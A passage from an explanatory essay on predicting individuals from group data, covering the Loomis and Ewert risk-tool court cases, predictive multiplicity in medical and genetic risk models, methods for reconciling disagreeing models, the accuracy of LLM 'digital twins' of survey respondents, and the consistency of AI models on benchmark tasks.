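The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) addressed this question. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores on all three scales. The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and refused probation, citing the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and his history. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that a sentence based on group data violated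 his right to an individualised one.

The court rejected the appeal. It accepted that COMPAS "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will reoffend" but compares the offender with a similar group. It held that judges may consider the scores along with other evidence, because more information helps them individualise the sentence. But they may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Reports that include COMPAS scores must carry a written warning that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not "a particular high-risk individual".

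Like the label that Pollanen proposed, this warning could lead judges to ignore the scores. The court didn't intend that, since it allowed the scores to inform decisions about supervision. Even without an algorithm, a judge who expects Loomis to reoffend because of his long record is still relying on what other people with long records have done, and usually has no figures for it.

The trial judge's remark to Loomis came close to the reading the warning is meant to prevent. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge later explained that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed in a concurrence that judges may consider the scores but may not rely on them. Justice Abrahamson also concurred, but would have required sentencing judges to put on record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the sentence, according to *Criminal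 Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review.

The choice of reference class also came up in the case. An expert witness for Loomis said that the trial court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that COMPAS used a national sample and that nobody had yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and it required reports to disclose this. It also quoted the state's corrections department, which explains that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at a young age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. That offender belongs both to a group with a raised risk and to the group of people with no violent record, and the score gives more weight to the first.

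Two years later, the choice of comparison group decided *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Supreme Court of Canada case. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged the prison service's use of five tools, including the VRAG and Static-99, because their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Hart and Rice, opponents in the earlier dispute, both gave evidence. Hart testified for Ewert that cultural bias probably affected the tools to some degree, but he could not say whether the effect was slight or profound. Rice testified for the government that the tools were valid for Indigenous offenders. The trial judge generally accepted Hart's evidence and gave little weight to Rice's.

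Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The government argued that a risk score can't be accurate or inaccurate, and can only predict well or badly. The Supreme Court answered that the service must therefore take steps to rely on scores that predict well. It ruled by seven votes to two that the service had broken the law, because it had known of concerns about these tools since 2000 and had not researched whether they worked for Indigenous inmates. Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong. The two dissenting judges thought that the law required only accurate record-keeping. All nine rejected his constitutional claims, since there was no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous inmates' risk.

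The judgment describes a risk score as accurate if it corresponds to the person's risk of reoffending. As Imrey and Dawid showed, nobody can check that for one inmate. Researchers can check whether Indigenous inmates with a given score reoffend as often as others with the same score, and the court said the service must do this kind of research if it wants to keep using the tools. The results would give Ewert a closer comparison group, though not a perfect one. Hart testified that acculturation is a matter of degree, so a tool might work better for some Indigenous inmates than for others.

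## Models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about the person

A person's estimated risk also depends on which model a hospital or court uses. Two models can have the same AUC but give the same patient very different risk estimates, as in this invented example of eight women with ovarian tumours.

| Patient | Tumour | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Malignant | 75% | 25% |
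| Beth | Malignant | 75% | 75% |
| Carla | Malignant | 75% | 75% |
| Dina | Malignant | 25% | 75% |
| Eve | Benign | 75% | 25% |
| Fay | Benign | 25% | 75% |
| Gail | Benign | 25% | 25% |
| Hope | Benign | 25% | 25% |

Both models have an AUC of 0.75 and are perfectly calibrated, since three of the four women given a 75% risk have cancer, as does one of the four given a 25% risk. With a cut-off of 50%, each model classifies six women correctly. Only model A is right about Rosa and Fay, and only model B is right about Dina and Eve, so these differences cancel out in every overall figure. But Rosa's estimated risk is 75% or 25% depending on which model her doctor uses.

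Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each 75% accurate can disagree about at most half of their classifications, and the two in the table reach that limit. Real models tend to share many of their mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that even when many equally good models exist, disagreement may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because it depends on how much the models' predictions overlap.

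### 59,400 models and the same 100 patients

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much models disagree about individual women's risk of ovarian cancer. They set aside 100 women who had had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, 49 of whom had malignant tumours, and estimated their risks with models trained on other patients. Their standard model was a logistic regression with six inputs: age, the tumour's size, its proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether an ultrasound scan showed small projections with blood flow.

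They then varied choices on which research teams often differ. They used 33 ways of building the model, including two machine-learning methods in place of logistic regression. They handled the data in six ways (for instance, measuring size by diameter or by volume) and took the training patients from one of three hospitals, in Leuven, Malmö or Rome. Training each of the 594 combinations (33 × 6 × 3) on 100 random samples produced 59,400 models. They did this three times, with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. No hospital had enough real patients for the larger samples, so the researchers generated synthetic ones that reproduced the patterns in the real records.

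The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 at every sample size. To measure how much the models disagreed about each woman, the researchers took the range containing the middle 95% of her estimated risks. The table gives the average width of this range across the 100 women, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of uncertainty | What varied | Range with 400 training patients | Range with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
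| Estimation | The random sample | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Model | How the researchers built the model | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Data | How they measured tumours and filled in missing values | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Population | Which hospital the training patients came from | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| All of these | Everything above | 0.46 | 0.39 |

With 10,000 training patients, chance differences in who was sampled might move a woman's estimated risk between 28% and 32%. When everything varied, a typical range was as wide as 10% to 49%, and one woman's range covered almost the whole scale from 0% to 100%.

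Many of these differences would not change a decision, since a doctor would probably treat risks of 50% and 80% alike. Barreñada and colleagues therefore also counted how many models put a woman on the opposite side of the 10% cut-off from the majority. With 10,000 training patients, 1% of models did so on average when only the sample varied, and 11% when everything varied. So two models picked at random from the 59,400 would put between 11% and 20% of the women on opposite sides of the cut-off.

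The AUC of 0.92 to 0.93 is an average. With 10,000 training patients, the AUCs of individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so poor models account for some of the spread in estimates. But the 27 versions of logistic regression had AUCs between 0.89 and 0.93, and the range of their estimates for the same woman still averaged 0.11.

A third of the models filled in missing CA125 values with the median for patients with the same outcome, which seems unrealistic because a doctor can't know the outcome before surgery. Since 26 of the 100 women had no CA125 result, this may have widened the total range. On the other hand, every model used the same six inputs, and real research teams would choose different ones. The researchers think that on balance they underestimated the uncertainty.

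### What more data can and cannot fix

Only estimation uncertainty, which arises because any sample differs somewhat from its population, shrank much as the samples grew. It is also the only kind of uncertainty that an ordinary confidence interval covers. Hart and colleagues' calculation for Jones was wrong, but the ovarian cancer results lend some support to their broader suspicion that such intervals make one person's risk estimate look more certain than it is.

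A larger sample doesn't settle whether to use logistic regression or a random forest, or whether to measure a tumour by its diameter or volume. Barreñada and colleagues recommend better training for researchers, pilot studies that compare types of model, and standard definitions for measurements. They warn that a huge dataset can make things worse if its measurements are less consistent.

More patients from one hospital also can't show what risks a model trained at another would estimate. In the training data, 23% of tumours were malignant in Malmö, 37% in Leuven and 50% in Rome. For about a quarter of the 100 women, the logistic regressions from the three hospitals disagreed about whether the risk was above the 10% cut-off, and larger samples did not reduce this share. Testing a model at several hospitals can reveal such differences, and updating it with local data can reduce them.

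The outcome itself is also uncertain, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Even if every model gave a woman a 40% risk of cancer, she still wouldn't know whether she had it.

### Genetic scores for heart disease

People can already buy genetic scores for their risk of heart disease, and the result can depend heavily on which score a company uses. Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, calculated 48 scores for each of 171,095 participants in an American research programme, 10.3% of whom had the disease. For 46 of the scores, the AUCs were equivalent to within 0.02, and so were the Brier scores. (A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.)

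Yet 20% of participants were in the top 5% of risk on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on another. This result depends on having so many scores to compare. If 46 scores were unrelated to each other, about 82% of people would be in both extremes by chance.

The intraclass correlation, which was 0.37, is a better guide to what one customer would experience. Roughly 37% of the variation in results came from consistent differences between people, and the rest came from differences between scores for the same person. If the scores follow bell curves, someone who bought two scores would have only about a one in 2,000 chance of being in the top 5% on one and the bottom 5% on the other. But only about 18% of the people in the top 5% on one score would also be in the top 5% on the other. A doctor who offered preventive treatment to the top 5% would therefore treat mostly different people after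 switching scores.

A commentary in The Hospitalist (2024) argues that the risk a doctor discusses with a patient depends more on the choice of score than on the patient's actual genetic risk. The intraclass correlation supports this for the 46 scores as a set. However, a margin of 0.02 is wide for scores that may add little to what age and sex predict, so some of the 46 were probably better than others. In preliminary results from the same project, the intraclass correlation was higher, at 0.73, among five scores that performed within 0.005 of each other, although some of those came from the same research teams.

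Scores can differ partly because their developers choose different DNA variants. *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank* (Clifton, Collister and colleagues, 2022) compared two scores each for breast cancer, high blood pressure and dementia. For each condition, the two scores had nearly the same AUC, but at least 20% of the variants in the older score had no close equivalent in the newer one.

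### Is usefulness across a population enough?

Barreñada and colleagues want models to inform doctors' decisions, not dictate them, but they still argue that a benefit to the population is reason enough to use a model. They accept that two models may be equally useful even when only one of them leads to treatment for a particular patient.

This is a good argument for a hospital that has to adopt some policy. If models A and B both lead to better decisions than treating everyone alike, using either is better than using neither. But the hospital has to show that its own model is useful, and the experiment suggests that a high AUC is not enough. The researchers measured usefulness on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than the best simple policy (here, surgery for everyone). With 10,000 training patients, the median score was 0.18, but individual models ranged from −1.5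 to 0.84. Those below zero would have led to worse decisions than operating on everyone, at least among these 100 women.

The argument also doesn't settle what to tell a patient when the models disagree about them. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that developers should look for such people and report the disagreement. On their reading, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report accuracy for specific people as well as for whole datasets. They propose training many models with similar overall accuracy and measuring how much their predictions differ for each person. An employer could then pass an applicant's file to a human reviewer if the models disagreed.

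The proposal is practical because it requires only retraining, and it would identify Rosa as a doubtful case. But it would miss some kinds of disagreement. Retraining a model only on data from Leuven would not show how a model from Rome would differ. Agreement between models also doesn't make a prediction accurate. In the table of eight women, both models give Gail a 25% risk, and both would give the same figure to a woman with cancer whose scan looked like Gail's.

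### Using disagreement to correct the models

Equally accurate models that disagree can always be improved on, at least by averaging them. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from a standard identity for two models:

error of the average = average of the two errors − D/4

The errors are average squared errors, and D is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. In the example of the eight women, each model has an error of 0.1875. The predictions differ by 0.5 for half the women, so D is 0.125. Averaging the predictions therefore lowers the error to 0.156. It also raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.875, because only Rosa, Dina, Eve and Fay are now tied at 50%.

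Eaton and colleagues use the identity in reverse to show that if combining models barely reduces the error, the models can't disagree much. For example, they consider two combinations of the same number of models, each built by regression and independently from the same population. They prove that the expected D between the two combinations is at most four times the reduction in error from doubling the number of models. If doubling would reduce the error by only 0.001, D is at most 0.004, which corresponds to a typical difference of about six percentage points. The result holds even if the models are inaccurate, so two combinations can agree closely and both predict poorly.

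Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein take a different approach in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. Their method, called Reconcile, uses the disagreement to find out where a model is wrong:

1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen margin, say 20 percentage points.
2. Divide these people into those for whom model A's prediction is higher and those for whom model B's is higher.
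3. In each group, compare both models' average predictions with the actual rate, using data on which neither model was trained.
4. Find the largest error, taking the size of the group into account, and shift that model's predictions for the group by the amount of the error.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than the margin for only a small chosen share of people.

The third step always finds an error, because if two average predictions are more than 20 points apart, the actual rate can't be within 10 points of both. Suppose each woman in the example represents 1,000 similar women. Model A's prediction is higher for Rosa's and Eve's groups, and half of those 2,000 women have cancer, so model A's 75% is 25 points too high and model B's 25% is 25 points too low. Reconcile corrects both to 50%, then does the same for Dina's and Fay's groups. In this case, the result is the same as averaging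 the two models' predictions.

Each correction reduces the model's average squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the correction. The error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. Roth and his co-authors prove that, given enough fresh data, it almost certainly ends with two models that are at least about as accurate as the originals and nearly agree about nearly everyone. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, but halving the share of people about whom they may still disagree requires roughly eight times as much.

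*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs of the Reconcile method on pairs of models from five datasets, including COMPAS. The models in each pair had similar accuracy, but their predictions differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. Reconcile always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was in the thousands, and in nearly all runs no disagreements of more than 20 points remained.

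But a 20-point margin is too loose for some decisions. If a woman's two estimates were 5% and 20%, they would count as agreeing, even though only the second is above the 10% cut-off for ovarian surgery. A smaller margin would help, but it would require more data.

With more than two models, the result can also depend on the order in which researchers reconcile them. Behzad and colleagues found that on one dataset, different orders gave final errors of 0.146 and 0.155, so the result is still partly arbitrary. Simple averaging sometimes had a lower error than Reconcile. The advantage of Reconcile is that one good model can correct several bad ones, whereas replacing just two or three models in a set with random guesses made a majority vote much worse.

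Roth and his co-authors stress that their method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right. After the corrections, both models give Rosa a 50% risk, even though she has cancer. A better test might have distinguished her from Eve, but neither model includes that information. As with Imrey and Dawid's two populations, the data can't show whether the women's real risks differ.

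The guarantee also assumes that both sides accept the same data as representative. With enough new patients from Leuven, Reconcile could resolve differences between two models' predictions for patients there, but it can't determine whether a woman who has just moved there from Rome should be compared with patients in Leuven or in Rome, which is the reference class problem again.

Finally, the models may still disagree about a few people. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* considers a complaint from Kasey, an imagined person in this last 1%. It suggests that an institution could give so few people extra attention, for instance from a panel of experts. If one outcome is clearly better for Kasey, the institution could also give him the benefit of the doubt and use the more favourable prediction. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* likewise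 suggests resolving ambiguity in favour of the person being assessed when the disagreement is close to the cut-off. That makes sense for a defendant, who would always prefer the lower risk score. It is less helpful for a woman with an ovarian tumour, who could be harmed by either a needless operation or a missed cancer. A second scan or a specialist's opinion would be more useful to her.

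## Simulated people: matching averages without matching individuals

The models in the last section each estimate one outcome, such as cancer or heart disease. Researchers and companies now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict a particular person's answers to almost any question. They give the model a description of the person, often including answers to earlier surveys, and ask it to answer as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

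Developers often cite a correlation between simulated and real answers as evidence that their digital twins are accurate. They can calculate this correlation in several ways, and a high value from one method does not imply a high value from another.

### Correlations across questions, people, groups and time

Suppose that four people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7.

| | "Family matters to me" | "I enjoy jazz" | "I would eat insects" |
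|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Jack | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Kate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Leo | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A simulator that always returns the average ratings would answer 6, 4 and 2 for everyone. Across the three questions, those answers correlate 0.94 with Ivy's and 0.87 with Jack's, because all four people care more about family than about eating insects. They are also off by only two thirds of a point on average. But the simulator gives everyone the same jazz rating, so its jazz ratings don't correlate with the real ones across people, and it can't show that Jack likes jazz more than Ivy does.

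Suppose instead that a simulator gets every difference between people right but swaps the averages for family and insects, so that its answers for Ivy are 3, 3 and 6. Its correlation across people is perfect for every question, but its correlation across questions is negative for every person.

Researchers can also correlate group averages. Suppose a simulator answers for each person with the average opinion in that person's state, and differences between states account for 4% of the variation in opinion. Its answers would correlate perfectly with the state averages, but their correlation with individuals' opinions would be only 0.2.

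As with Kennaway's typists, none of these correlations shows how one person changes over time. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar showed that findings about differences between people rarely carry over to changes within a person, as Borsboom and Haslbeck explain in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*. They carry over if everyone follows the same process and that process is stable over time, but these are strict conditions for psychological processes.

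Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, used repeated measurements of the same people to compare correlations across people with correlations within each person over time. They found up to four times as much variance among individuals as in groups. *Person, Population, Mechanism*, a later review, highlights their results on fear and avoidance. Fear and avoidance always went together across people, but within some people they were unrelated over time, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it. A therapist who relied on the correlation across people would wrongly expect those patients to avoid a situation more when they were more afraid of it.

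### What the 85% figure divides

The best-known result about digital twins is that they reproduce people's survey answers with 85% accuracy. It comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), whose paper is now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of Americans' attitudes.

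*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% was relative to participants' own consistency. It was the share of answers that the simulations got right, divided by the share that participants themselves repeated two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, the ratio is 85%.

The division is reasonable because nobody can perfectly predict a person who keeps changing their mind, but the ratio doesn't show how well a simulator would do without knowing anything about the person. The current version of the paper, which uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, gives the figures needed to calculate this. The last column of the table places each method on a scale from 0% (the accuracy of guessing the most common answer) to 100% (people's own consistency).

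| Prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
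| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A simulation can therefore reach a ratio of 75% without any information about the person, and adding demographics barely raises it. But the twins given both interviews and surveys achieve two thirds of the possible gain, which is good evidence that they capture something about individuals. In a further test with 200 participants, these twins agreed with the real person on 73% of questions and with a simulation of no particular person on 64%. The demographic twins agreed with the real person on only 61% and with that simulation on 75%.

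The improvement did not extend to behaviour. Participants also played five economic games for real money, choosing, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, while guessing the average choice for every person was off by 0.28.

### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on a much wider range of questions. The researchers built twins of 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording their plans beforehand.

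They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with each error measured as a fraction of the answer scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the error is 1/6 and the accuracy is 0.83.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
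| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means that the model's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average. With no information about the person, they were off by 1.6. Giving the model more than 500 of the person's answers reduced the average error by less than a tenth of a point, and the difference between using the full data and using demographics alone was not statistically significant.

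The personal data made more difference to the correlation across people, although a correlation of 0.20 still ranks only about 56% of pairs correctly. (The model given nothing about the person reached 0.08 because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

Peng and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Simulated twins based only on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on each person's full data might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

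They also point out that Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations because they calculated them across questions for each participant. The personality results in the current version of Park's paper illustrate the problem. The demographic twins' estimates correlated 0.73 with participants' real scores on five traits, but were off by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as giving everyone the sample average. A simulator can achieve such a high correlation if it knows which traits people generally score high on.

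Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins, using the people Peng and colleagues later re-surveyed. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce.

### What the twins miss

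A low correlation across people could mean that the twins lack information, or that people answer partly at random. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated the two explanations with data from 2,058 people who answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. For each question, they measured how far each person's answer was above or below the average. About 61% of the variation in these differences was stable between the two occasions, and the other 39% was noise that no twin could predict.

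The twins explained 5.3% of the variation, or about 9% of what was possible. Of the 61 percentage points that were stable, only 6 came from some people's tendency to give higher ratings than others on nearly everything. The other 55 came from particular likes and opinions, such as enjoying jazz but hating cilantro. The twins recovered only a tenth of that part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

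Ahn and colleagues also compared twins from four datasets with a simulator like the one in the jazz example, which gives everyone the average answer. The simulator was more accurate than the twins in all four. In the data with repeated answers, its accuracy was 93% of people's consistency with themselves, compared with 89% for the twins. A method that can't distinguish between people can therefore score above the well-known 85% on this kind of ratio.

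This comparison favors the average a little, because the average comes from real people's answers to the same question, and anyone who had those answers might not need a simulation. Twins can also predict less accurately than the average because their answers are too high or too low for everyone, even if they distinguish between people. But the results were still weak after the researchers subtracted the averages. The twins then explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the four datasets, equivalent to correlations of 0.13 to 0.33.

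### Why richer data sometimes helps

Park's best twins did comfortably better than guessing the most common answer, while none of the twins Ahn and colleagues tested did better than guessing the average. One likely reason is that Park's interviews covered many of the same subjects as the survey. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring about four in ten. Park and colleagues also used a newer model.

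The results of Ahn and colleagues also suggest that twins predict better when their personal data is relevant to the question. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the question-specific part that the twins recovered was 13.4% of the variation. On 29 questions about other things, it was 0.4%, although people's answers to those questions were nearly as stable. The twins' personal data included political views, which help predict support for a policy but may not help much with an unrelated choice.

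Missing information only partly explains the twins' weak predictions of individuals. An ordinary regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the same personal records explained 15.4% of the variation, compared with the twins' 5.3%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, but its result still shows that the records contained useful information that the language model did not turn into correct predictions.

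Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, can help for the same reason. The most accurate model in Park's study was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting. But the benefit may not extend to new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that its developers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation between people in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 others, less than a model without the extra training explained.

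Fine-tuning can also make simulated people's answers vary more realistically without making them match the individuals better. In Peng's study, the spread of the twins' answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93% after fine-tuning, but the twins recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before.

Language models' predictions of other facts about people are similarly uneven. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave models records from 31 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and social surveys. They hid one entry in each record and asked for the probability that it had a particular value. Across 316 such tasks, the AUC for GPT-4o-mini ranged from below 0.5 to above 0.9. Its median AUC on the datasets' main outcomes was 0.72, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o, a larger model.

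The probabilities were inaccurate. In the median dataset, GPT-4o-mini's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 24 percentage points on average. For many outcomes they were consistently too high or too low, so the model often ranked people well but misestimated how common the outcome was. On tasks where a model did well overall, its more extreme probabilities were more likely to be right, so a user could rely on those predictions and have a person decide the less certain cases.

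Ren and colleagues also found that only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUC was due to differences between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset. A twin's correct predictions of someone's income and religion are weak evidence that it will predict their health or their vote. Ren and colleagues therefore warn against validating a simulator on answers researchers already have and then trusting it on a question nobody has asked.

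### Why matching averages is not enough

Psychologists often care less about individual answers than about the effect of an experiment, such as whether people choose differently when the same options are worded as gains or as losses. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026) reconstructed 12 classic experiments of this kind and compared real participants with their LLM twins. In the wording experiment, average answers to the two versions differed by 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins. These effects were similar, but among people who saw the same version, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was only 0.003.

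If we shuffled the twins' answers among everyone who saw the same version of the question, Ivy might get the answer from Leo's twin, and Leo the answer from Kate's. Each version would keep the same set of answers, so its average and spread would not change, and the difference between versions would still be 0.94. A researcher who looked only at averages and distributions could not tell whether each answer belonged to the right person.

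Ahn and colleagues shuffled the twins from Peng's study 10,000 times. Before shuffling, the twins explained 4.4% of the variation between people. After shuffling, they never explained more than 0.04%. So the original twins contained some information about individuals, but the averages could not have revealed it.

Across Wang's 12 experiments, the median correlation within each version was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment where the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. Only seven of the 12 average effects went in the right direction, and only two were within 25% of the size of the human effect.

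Even a correct average may not show that a model can simulate people. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins tend to stick with a preselected option, as people do. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new one. The model had probably learned the published result from its training text.

### When only the average matters

If a company only wants to know which of two slogans is more popular, it doesn't matter whether simulated answers are matched to the right people. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups of Europeans will answer survey questions without using individual records. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84% of the time, where a system that predicted no differences would score 50%. On questions absent from its training data,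 about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. This improved on the simple guess of using the national figure for every group, which was already close at 5.6%.

Digital twins can also get averages wrong. In Peng's 19 studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that the twins' average is about as precise as an average from ten people. A twin study with thousands of simulated participants can therefore be less reliable than a very small survey.

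Researchers can correct such errors by combining the twins' answers with some from real people. Suppose 10,000 twins give a policy an average rating of 5.2 out of 7. The researchers survey 500 of the real people and find that their ratings average 0.4 points lower than their twins'. They subtract 0.4 and estimate the overall average at 4.8. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives valid estimates even if the twins are badly biased, provided the 500 people are representative.

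How many participants the twins can replace depends on the correlation r between their answers and the real ones across people. The variance of the estimate can fall to 1 − r² times that of the survey alone, if researchers weight the twins' answers optimally and have an unlimited supply of twins. At r = 0.2, the variance falls by 4%, so a study that needed 1,000 participants would need 960. Cutting the number to 900 would take a correlation of about 0.32.

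None of the 12 experiments reached that level. Wang and colleagues simulated studies with 10% fewer participants than planned. At the original sample sizes, the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 attempts per experiment. They then tried a more favourable subject, how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other's attitudes, where the twins' party was directly relevant. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.22. Even under favourable assumptions, no model reduced the variance by more than about 7%.

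That is a small gain given that each twin is built from hundreds of a person's answers, although using the twins could be worthwhile if they already exist and real participants are expensive. Wang and colleagues see more promise in exploratory work, such as testing a questionnaire or choosing which experiments to run, because researchers would still collect human answers before drawing conclusions.

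## AI benchmark scores and success on a particular task

Someone choosing a language model for everyday work, such as fixing software or answering customers, has a benchmark score but wants to know whether the model will succeed at the next task. A score of 90% doesn't show whether the model fails by chance on any task or fails on the same tasks every time.

### Two ways to score 90%

Suppose model A has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the other 10%.

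| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt at a random task | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds on all of five random tasks, with one attempt at each | 59% | 59% |
| Succeeds five times in a row on one random task | 59% | 90% |
| Succeeds at least once in five attempts at one random task | over 99.9% | 90% |

The first two rows are the same for both models, so a benchmark that allows one attempt per task can't distinguish them, however many tasks it contains. Imrey and Dawid's two imaginary populations of offenders posed the same problem, but a tester, unlike a court, can easily repeat the attempt.

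Which model is better depends on the work. A programmer who can immediately see whether code runs would prefer model A, because a second or third attempt nearly always fixes a failure. A company that needs the same kind of report every night would prefer model B. If B gets the report right once, it will get it right every night, whereas A would fail about three times a month.

Real models fall between the two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 software tasks, including repeated attempts by a model at the same task. They calculated that if attempts were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person, about 60% of these sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. So tasks that take people equally long can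 differ considerably in how hard they are for a model, and a model tends to fail the same tasks each time.

Ten attempts at one task give less information about a model's average than single attempts at ten different tasks, so Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives repeated attempts less weight. But only repeated attempts at the same task can show whether a model is more like A or B.

### Easy questions, answered consistently

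In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured consistency on tasks that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, they form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations.

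The researchers tested 18 models and scored them in several ways. The table gives the results for the best five.

| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| A right answer on a single try | 96–98% |
| At least one success in several tries | 100% |
| Consistent success across repeated tries and close variants | 80.5–92.4% (average 85.8%) |

The gap between the last two rows means these models could answer the questions but did not do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Faisal identifies the model with 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

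Even a single-try score of 97% can be too low for work with many steps. If a job has 20 simple steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success, the model will complete all 20 correctly only about 54% of the time.

However, these models' average accuracy over all easy questions is probably higher than 97%. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if reviewers agreed that failing it would look absurd for such a capable system and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This excluded easy questions that all five models answered reliably. The bias is weaker for the newest models, since the five used for selection were older ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

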